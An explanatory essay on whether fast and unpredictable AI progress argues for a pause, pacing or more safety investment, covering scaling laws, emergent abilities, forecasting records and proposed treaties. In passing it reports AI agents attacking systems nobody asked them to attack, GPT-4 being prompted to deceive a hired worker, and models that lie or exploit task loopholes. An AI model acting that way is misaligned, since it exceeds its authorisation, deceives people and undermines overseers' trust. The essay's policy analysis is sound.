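# Whether fast and unpredictable AI progress favours a pause or investment in safety

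## What is being decided, and what "fast" and "unpredictable" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become more capable quickly, and often in ways that forecasters missed. People who agree on this still disagree about how to respond. Some want developers to stop building stronger systems until someone can show that they are safe. Others want development to continue, with far more money and talent spent on safety. Still others want a slower pace, or one that depends on test results. The debate concerns a small part of AI, the training of the next frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). In March 2023, the frontier model was OpenAI's GPT-4. By late 2026, frontier models included Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

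A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values. To train one, developers run an enormous body of text through it, compare its guess at each next piece of text with what comes next, and adjust the values to shrink the error. They then train it further on tasks such as writing software. "Compute" means the chips and the processing they do. Abilities such as fixing a program or planning a break-in come from training rather than from code an engineer wrote. Developers learn which abilities a model has by testing it, which is one reason those abilities can surprise them.

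According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from new technology, most researchers regarded the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power (*FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, 2023). This makes compute attractive to regulators, who can count chips without first agreeing on what intelligence is. But they can infer little from the amount of computation about which abilities a model will have.

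### Four responses

A halt, or pause, is a stop to training more capable models. It can last for a fixed time, such as six months, and end regardless of what researchers have learned by then. It can also last until developers meet a condition, which may never happen. Neither kind has to affect models already in use.

Pacing means slowing the growth of capability without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), used the word for an arrangement in which companies keep training models but take long enough to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. He expected progress to "still seem fast" under this arrangement.

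Continued development with more safety investment means putting more money, staff and compute into safety without changing the pace of development. Safety work includes alignment (getting a model to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), testing, monitoring, and protecting models from theft.

Adaptive control means repeatedly measuring capability or danger and adjusting the permitted pace to the result. It usually relies on capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability at which developers must have a stated safeguard in place or stop. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic already has rules of this type and must add safeguards as its models reach specified levels. OpenAI proposed something similar for the whole industry in November 2026. Anews' *OpenAI proposes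 limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the limits in this plan could move as safeguards improve.

In everyday use, "slowing down AI" covers several of these without distinguishing them. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) used the phrase for a general drop in speed, such as when funding declines; a shift of people and money from riskier work to other work; and a halt to whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Someone could favour any one of these and oppose the other two.

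The four responses can be combined. The 2023 open letter, the best-known call for a halt, also demanded public funding for safety research. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, moved technical staff to safety and security work during the delay, and set a 14-day wait before using newly trained models to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The plan combined a short halt, some safety investment and a little pacing. Adaptive control can also lead to a halt if test results are bad enough.

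So the dispute is often about order and emphasis. Developers could stop first and do safety research during the pause, or do the research as they build and stop if a test fails. There is still a real conflict, because some safety research requires studying powerful models. A long pause would keep researchers from studying the next ones, while continuing to build would give researchers access to those models but expose everyone else to them too.

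### Speed and unpredictability

Speed is how much AI capability grows in a given time, and unpredictability is how far off forecasts of that growth are. Either can occur without the other, and they call for different precautions.

| | Forecasts are usually right | Forecasts often miss |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Ordinary planning: build each safeguard when its turn comes. A bridge rusts at a known rate, and engineers repaint it on schedule. | A safety margin: build early, and build for more than the forecast. Strain on an earthquake fault grows slowly, but nobody can name the day it will slip. |
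| Fast progress | A timetable: start now, hire more people, meet the date. The tide crosses a flat beach quickly, at the hour printed in the tide table. | No date to work to, and little time to correct a mistake. A wildfire runs before a shifting wind. |

A little arithmetic shows how the two do their damage. Suppose that forecasters expect a dangerous ability in *T* months, that it could arrive as much as *e* months early, and that a safeguard against it takes *L* months to build. The safeguard is sure to be ready only if

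*T* − *e* ≥ *L*.

Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build and must be ready before AI gains an ability that forecasters expect in 18 months. If the forecast could be off by three months, the builders can count on 15 months, which is enough. If it could be off by nine, they can count on only nine months, even though progress is no faster. Faster progress can cause the same shortfall even when the forecast is as good as in the first case. If the ability is expected in 12 months and the forecast could be off by three, the builders can again count on only nine months.

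The failure is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Slowing development raises *T*, better forecasting and testing reduce *e*, and more safety research reduces *L*. Slowing may also increase *e*, since forecasts of more distant dates can be further off. If *T* and *e* double from 18 and nine months to 36 and 18, the builders can still count on 18 months instead of nine. That gain depends on safety researchers working as fast as before while everyone else slows down, and on their knowing which safeguard to build.

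Advocates of restraint often appeal to both properties at once. The 2023 letter objected both to the speed of development, which it called an "out-of-control race", and to "unpredictable black-box models". Amodei's case for pacing relies mostly on speed. He argued that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. This kind of argument needs a fairly confident forecast, so someone who believed that nobody can say anything about next year's models could not use it.

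### When, which, and how much harm

"Unpredictable" can mean that people are unsure when an ability will arrive, which ability it will be, or how much harm it will do.

Uncertainty about timing is a reason to prepare early. Parents know that a baby will probably walk, but the first steps may come at nine months or at eighteen, so it makes sense to fit the stair gate early. Scott Alexander applied similar reasoning to AI in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He wrote that AI had moved faster since 2017 than most people expected, and that something can happen soon even when nobody has any idea when it will happen.

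A year later the same parents know that the toddler will learn some new trick this month, but not whether it will be opening the front door or climbing the bookcase. A stair gate prevents neither, so they have to watch the child and the whole house. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute could point to two AI models with abilities they were not built for. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model meant to design medicines could design biochemical weapons. GPT-4's developers had documented how people could prompt it to trick a hired worker into solving a test meant to keep machines out.

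Uncertainty about harm is different again. When the child is grown and passes a driving test, the family knows the ability and the date, but not whether the years ahead will bring a scraped bumper or a death. Amodei's argument about a 2026 security incident depends on this kind of uncertainty. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults and greater capabilities could take over much of the internet, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That figure is his estimate, and a reader could doubt it while accepting everything he says about capability.

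Progress on one of these questions need not help with the others. A trend line that correctly predicts when coding skill will next jump may be useless for predicting whether the model with that skill will also deceive its testers, or what would happen if it did.

### From the 2023 letter to the turn of 2026

Before 2023, even people who feared human extinction from AI had mostly set aside the idea of slowing it down. Grace collected their reasons in December 2022: careful developers would lose an arms race to reckless ones, worldwide coordination looked hopeless, and safety work might go best just before the dangerous systems arrived, in which case an early delay would achieve little. She thought many of these reasons were at least somewhat wrong, and pointed out that societies had held back other valuable technologies, including nuclear energy and human cloning, over safety or ethics.

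The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a widely reported open letter published shortly after the release of GPT-4, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

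They argued that developers were racing to build digital minds that no one could "understand, predict, or reliably control", with far less planning than such a change deserved. They warned of propaganda, the automation of jobs, the replacement of humans by nonhuman minds, and the loss of control of civilisation. They said developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that this confidence must be stronger when the possible effects are larger. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check them. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, and liability for harm.

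The Future of Life Institute conceded within days that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months, and said it hoped rival companies would use the pause to start coordinating. It added that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. As a precedent, it cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

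The industry did not pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite stop. Companies invested heavily in infrastructure for larger models, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025. Nobody tried the pause, so there is no direct evidence of what it would have achieved. Amodei later judged that it had made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones.

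In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans, and lists the former White House strategist Steve Bannon as another signatory. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the statement called for a global ban and not another temporary pause. The prohibition covers less than the 2023 demand, since a model can be more powerful than GPT-4 and still fall well short of superintelligence. But the 2023 pause could have ended after six months with nothing settled, whereas the prohibition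 would last until both conditions are met.

In 2026, leaders of AI companies joined the calls for restraint. In September Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk publicly backed him, although Outlook India reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow. In November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These statements were not calls for a general halt. OpenAI still considered it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

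### Two arguments with a premise missing

Uncertainty about the future does not by itself show whether AI will be safe or disastrous. Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* (2023) discusses a March 2023 post in which the economist Tyler Cowen stressed "radical uncertainty" about AI and asked what kind of civilisation turns away from the challenge of more intelligence. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander named the step from "we can't predict anything about it" to "it'll be fine" the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". A kinder reading of Cowen is that deep uncertainty counts against any one detailed story of catastrophe, but many unlikely stories can add up to a considerable risk. Concluding that AI will be a disaster because we can't predict anything about it is no better than the reasoning Alexander criticised.

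The argument that we should pause AI development because we cannot predict it needs a further premise, that pausing is less dangerous than continuing. This might be true because some of the possible harms would be irreversible, but it might be false if a pause mostly gives the lead to a more reckless developer. Those who want a temporary pause must also believe that someone can use the time well.

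The unpredictability of AI progress is a reason to prepare only if preparations can work against a danger nobody has identified and will be ready before it comes. Secure computers and practised emergency teams are useful against many kinds of surprise, but a test for one dangerous ability does not help with another that its designers never thought of.

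## How well AI progress has been predicted

Developers can predict quite accurately how well, on average, a new AI model will guess the next piece of text. They have much more trouble predicting what it will be able to do. Much of the argument over whether AI progress is predictable comes from confusing these two kinds of prediction.

### Scaling laws

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its loss on a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, and zero for a probability of 1. Developers average the loss over a large body of text that the model did not see in training.

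Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the average falls along a regular curve as models get bigger and train with more data and compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form, which in slightly simplified notation is

*L*(*C*) = *F* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*).

*L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and *F* is a floor that no amount of compute removes. Researchers fit *A* and *α* to their experiments. In many experiments on language models, *α* is small. If *α* were 0.05, ten times as much compute would cut the loss above the floor by about 11 percent, and halving that loss would take about a million times as much compute. Although the gains require large increases in compute, they are regular. On logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor forms a nearly straight line, which a developer can fit to small models and extend to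 a large one.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Engineers fitted a curve to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after the training run started, without using any of its partial results, and it closely matched the final loss. Few forecasts in this field are as good. The curve is still only a fit to the tested range, since its slope can differ from one experimental set-up to another.

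Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it may barely change when a model gets much better at one task. Suppose that one token in a million belongs to the answer to a sum, and that a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to zero. The model has gone from very bad to perfect at arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.000003. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

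### The dispute over sudden abilities

Ganguli and his co-authors, who worked at Anthropic, collected examples of specific abilities that improved abruptly as models grew. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (adjustable values) got three-digit additions right less than 1 percent of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8 percent right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 percent right. On a broad exam called MMLU, where guessing earns 25 percent, every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, and the largest version scored 60 percent.

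Ganguli and colleagues thought that harmful abilities could arrive the same way. They also pointed out that developers may not know what a finished model can do until someone happens to give it the right input. The game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 adapted for fantasy role-play, and players found ways to make it discuss any topic. Scaling laws add to this problem by giving investors confidence that a larger model will be better overall, which encourages companies to build it before anyone knows what it will be better at.

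Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined such jumps as emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger models have, and which therefore couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one case it describes, GPT-3 was given one worked example and did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers mistakenly suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was responsible, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design as GPT-3 and several times as much compute.

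Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. All-or-nothing marking can make steady improvement look sudden. For example, if a model doing a sum with a five-digit answer has a chance *p* of getting each digit right, and the digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent, while the average number of wrong digits falls in even steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

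In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested whether apparently sudden gains in ability came from how answers were scored. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the sudden jump in performance disappeared. When they tested it on many more sums, the small versions, which had seemed unable to do them at all, were right slightly more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large set of tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

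This matters for safety because steady improvement in small models can serve as a warning. If researchers can see *p* rising, they can estimate when models will start to get whole answers right. But all-or-nothing scoring is often what matters in practice, since a program for breaking into a computer may fail because of a single wrong character. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, make a similar objection with the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

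Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the reply in their 2022 paper. They found that on six tasks, small models' loss was already improving while their test scores stayed near chance, but they said this did not tell them at what size the scores would jump. They also gave examples, including French-to-English translation, where scores rose sharply even when the scoring gave partial credit.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to forecast, because researchers have to predict the probabilities a model will give to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose that a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10 percent and the most likely wrong answer 5 percent, while a larger model gives them 20 and 25 percent. The larger model picks the wrong answer, even though it gives the right one twice the probability that the small model does.

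In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that the log-probability of the right answer followed compute closely for about 90 percent of a set of science questions. When they compared the right answer's probability with those of the wrong answers on offer, this was true of only 40 percent. Using the Brier score, which gives credit for near misses and had removed some of the jumps in the 2023 paper, did not restore the lost predictability, so performance can be hard to forecast even when its curve is smooth.

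### What the work of 2025 and 2026 adds

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved smoothly enough to forecast. On the rest, scores jumped, fell, rose before falling, or followed no clear trend. The result could also depend on the experimental set-up. On one test of common sense, scores went up and down with scale in one research group's experiments but followed a clean line in another's.

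The count by Lourie and colleagues is the nearest thing to a base rate for surprise, but its data came from existing experiments. Some of these used models with no more than a billion parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards. The researchers also thought better methods might make more tasks predictable.

Chance also affects how predictable progress looks. Before training, a developer picks a random seed, a number that determines the model's starting values, among other things. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models of various sizes, with models of the same size differing only in their seeds. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add numbers longer than any in its training and one that had not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model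 at each size could see a steady improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

The researchers then tested something closer to a real language model. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, randomly reset the last layers of each, and trained them further on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, almost every copy failed even to answer in the right format. At 10 percent, the copies split into a group that failed and a group that had at least learned the format. Above 20 percent, nearly all succeeded. A model three times the size succeeded consistently at 10 percent. The split at 10 percent also appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of correct answers, so strict scoring cannot explain it.

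*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes something similar within single training runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned which earlier words to draw on for a task, and the timing varied with the random seed.

If frontier models behave like this, developers could at best forecast the probability that the next model will have an ability, because they would not know which group it will fall into. Nobody has trained hundreds of frontier models to test whether they do. Larger models may also have spare capacity for skills that small ones learn only by luck.

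Berti and colleagues report, however, that Sun and Wang compared 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. The curves bent and sometimes turned down, but gradually. This is consistent with the experiments on seeds, since an average over thousands of models would hide a jump in any one of them.

Forecasting methods have improved as well. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a neural network that predicts other models' scores from their losses on individual tokens. It beat a standard scaling formula by 44 percent on average across 66 tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews work in which more sensitive measures made five well-known benchmarks over 80 percent predictable from experiments with 0.01 percent of the target compute. That work was meant to help choose training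 data, which is easier than predicting when a new ability will arrive.

The 2023 critics were right about many of the early examples, but some jumps are real, and some smooth curves are unpredictable anyway. All the better methods also rely on scores from an existing test, so they cannot predict performance on a task that nobody has thought to test.

### A smooth index and a sudden benchmark

A recent frontier model scored close to what the trend implied. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. Its September 2026 estimate was 14. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Adding 15 points a year to GPT-5's score gives about 166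 for September 2026, about one point below Astra's score.

Even this average has not been steady. Epoch found that the index grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-4 would have given a forecast of about 154 for September 2026, which is 13 points too low, or most of a year's progress at the current rate.

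ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small game-like environments in which the player has to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Over the same period of less than six months, Epoch's trend would have added about 7 points to its index.

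The 62.7 percent comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and is the fair figure to compare with earlier ones. Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A forecast of 95 percent by September could therefore have been badly wrong or nearly right, depending on the harness.

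One benchmark is not enough to show how common such leaps are, and this one stands out partly because its designers built it around tasks that models could not yet do. But a forecaster could have had the index nearly right in September 2026 and still missed one of the year's largest changes.

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that AI's cognitive abilities have increased smoothly, even as public opinion swings every few months between believing that AI has hit a wall and believing that everything is about to change. He says that with more compute and training, models get predictably better at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". Epoch's index supports him on the broad trend. His statement about every skill is harder to reconcile with Lourie's 46 tasks, although a skill can improve over several generations of models and still be erratic from one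 to the next. Amodei also co-wrote the 2022 paper that compared abilities to the weather and argued that progress can be surprising.

### Doubling times

An index has no natural unit, so it is hard to know what 15 points would mean for anyone's work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses time instead. It finds out how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it has a 50% chance of success. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself might finish or fail in five minutes.

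GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's was 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

The choice among these rates makes an enormous difference. If the horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every *d* days, then after two years, or 730 days, it is

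*H* = 12 × 2^(730/*d*) hours.

The results below are an illustration and not a forecast.

| Data used to find the trend | Doubling time | Horizon after two years | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 160 hours | 4 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 570 hours | 14 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 3,500 hours | 88 |

At the slowest rate, a model in early 2028 would have an even chance of finishing a project that takes a person a month, and at the fastest, one that takes more than a year and a half. All three rates come from one dataset, so the forecaster's choice of starting year accounts for most of the difference. A longer window includes more data. A shorter one is better if progress really has sped up, but a brief spurt can skew its estimate. The Anthropic essay *When AI builds itself* (2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months, which is between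 the estimates from the two shorter windows.

The choice of growth rate matters much less over a few months, since the slow and fast forecasts differ by a factor of about two after six months and about 22 after two years. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, the slow rate gives about 7 hours for Opus 4.6, released six months later, and the fast rate gives about 15. The measured value was 12 hours. This comparison is rough because METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent.

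Forecasts of compute diverge in the same way. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, multiplies three yearly trends: hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5, spending on it grows by about 2.5, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grows a little over 11-fold each year, which the report rounds down to 10. The report also cites an estimate that algorithms become 6 times as efficient each year. Using 6 instead of 3 doubles the yearly growth factor, so after five years the two forecasts differ by a factor of 32.

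They consider compute easier to predict than the abilities it will produce. They warn that the median forecast may be a poor guide to decisions if growth is exponential or faster. A government that prepared for the middle row of the table would be ready for a future only one-sixth as advanced as the one in the bottom row.

### How forecasters have done

Experts have tended to underestimate AI progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). It compared their answers with recent results and concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

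Forecasters have also come to think that they predicted general AI too early. On Metaculus, a website where people post and update predictions, median dates for general AI have moved later. In late July 2026 they were August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the first general one. Neither date has come, so nobody can score these forecasts yet.

Scores on a particular test may rise faster than experts expect, while general competence takes longer to follow than enthusiasts expect. A forecaster who underestimated progress on one benchmark and then shortened every estimate could therefore predict general AI too early.

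Some of the spread also comes from differing definitions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050, provided that it comes before 2100, which is nearly two decades after the later Metaculus date. But the survey used a demanding definition, under which AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Two people who expect the same from next year's models could give very different dates if they define artificial general intelligence differently.

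### Timing, abilities and harm

Of the three things "unpredictable" can refer to, forecasters have predicted timing best, at least for broad progress over about a year. Developers can forecast a model's loss, and Epoch's index has stayed close to its recent trend. Forecasts over several years vary widely, but people can compare them with what happened and correct them.

Forecasting which abilities a model will have is harder. Most of the tasks that Lourie and his colleagues examined did not follow a usable trend, and researchers already had tests for those tasks.

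Harm is harder to predict than what models will be able to do or when. This is a judgement, since months and damage have no common unit, but a forecast of harm has to get more things right. Harm depends on a model's abilities and when they arrive, but also on who uses the model, what it does when nobody is checking, and how well its targets have protected themselves. There is no scaling law for those last three factors, and there have been too few serious incidents to show whose forecasts deserve trust. Amodei is confident about the trend in capability but much less confident about harm. He allows that AI could advance quickly without some or all of the dangers he describes, and that there may be others he has not considered.

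## The case for halting development under uncertainty

Forecasters know least about how much harm AI will do, and people who want a halt base their case on this uncertainty. They argue that nobody can rule out that the next model will be dangerous, that some of the possible harm would be permanent, and that developers should stop until they can show that what they are building is safe.

In *Stop!*, the investor Geoff Ralston (2026) makes this case to the people building frontier models. He grants that nobody knows for sure whether such models will take control. But nobody knows how to align them reliably either, so we can't be sure how they will act. He wants "clear evidence that the systems are safe" before anyone builds AI that rapidly improves itself. On this view, uncertainty is a reason not to proceed, because developers have to prove safety first.

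In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) also wants a pause now, after almost a decade at OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, where he was chief scientist. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent and thinks that what people do in the next two to 10 years will determine the outcome. He doesn't claim the figure is precise. It reflects how many basic disputes about AI are still open, and he doesn't expect anyone to settle them "until it's too late to change course". Tom Reed (2026), who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about how their successors will behave.

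### A limit set low on purpose

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, have drafted a treaty to stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition for this purpose, led by the United States and China. People could go on using existing models.

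The draft limits training runs by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform during training. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly four times the threshold for the ban.

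Scher and colleagues set a low limit of 10^24 because "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels", and because they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They don't claim that danger begins at that figure. Similarly, a town that doesn't know how much weight an old bridge can carry sets a low limit, because sending lorries on an unnecessary detour is better than letting one fall into the river.

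Better algorithms and data keep raising what a developer can get from the same amount of compute. A training run that produced a harmless model in 2025 could produce a much stronger one by the time a treaty took effect. This is a reason for the draft treaty's compute limit, even though companies had released many models above it by late 2025 and none had caused a catastrophe. For the same reason, the draft would restrict some research into algorithms as well as training.

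Scher and colleagues believe, as they say many experts do, that AI has around a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. They call this risk unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They also doubt that alignment research will succeed in time. Developers still can't stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or stop models from lying and exploiting loopholes in their tasks, and harder problems may appear only in systems too powerful for people to recover from a failure. The present failures are well documented, but the claim that they will persist is a forecast that more safety research could prove wrong.

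In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti of the nonprofit ControlAI proposes what sounds like a narrower measure than a general pause. Governments would prohibit only superintelligence, which he describes as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. Other AI development would continue. Legislators had taken up the idea by September 2026. Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one in the United States.

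A ban on superintelligence has to set a limit below it. If nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence, a cautious government has to set that limit low, and the narrow ban starts to resemble a broad one. Scher and colleagues set their limit below models that already exist for this reason.

Miotti also rejects pacing, on the grounds that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That seems too strong, because a slower approach would give safety researchers more time, which would help unless they had no use for it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

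### Points of no return

Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft agreement, thinks a government that finds all this plausible but waits until the danger is clearer might no longer be able to call a halt. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines 15 developments that would make a halt harder and assesses how difficult each would be to reverse.

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less compute; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can run and copy itself without people |
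| Difficult | Chips spreading too widely to track; chip production in too many places to track; training runs split across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Ways to evade chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence |

Better algorithms could make a halt unenforceable even if no one intended that. Peter Barnett cites estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs ten times the legal compute limit today, it would fall within the limit in about two years at the slow rate and about seven months at the fast rate. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but monitoring would no longer be practical if a single consumer chip were eventually enough.

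A model is hard to withdraw once it has been trained. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the leading downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even a developer that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival government.

Nobody knows where these points of no return lie. For example, nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could on its own set off the development of a dangerous successor. Peter Barnett writes that governments may find out only "once we have passed a threshold that we couldn't see in advance", and concludes that they should act early.

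The actions he recommends fall short of a halt. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor chip use, require developers to report what their models can do, and expand diplomacy between the United States and China. Governments could do all of this while companies continued to train larger models.

His premises, though, also give a reason to halt now. He writes that rules which let anyone develop a catastrophically dangerous model may fail to preserve the option of restraint, and that nobody knows what a model will be able to do before its developers train it. If he is right on both points, any large training run might remove that option, however well governments track the chips. How strong this reason is depends on how likely the next run is to produce a catastrophically dangerous model, and he gives no estimate.

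### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) explains why it can be worth delaying a step that nobody can undo, using the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it. A country that preserves a valley this year can still dam it next year, but it can't get the valley back after damming it. If better information is on its way, preserving the valley has an extra value, called option value, because the country can still use that information to decide whether to build the dam.

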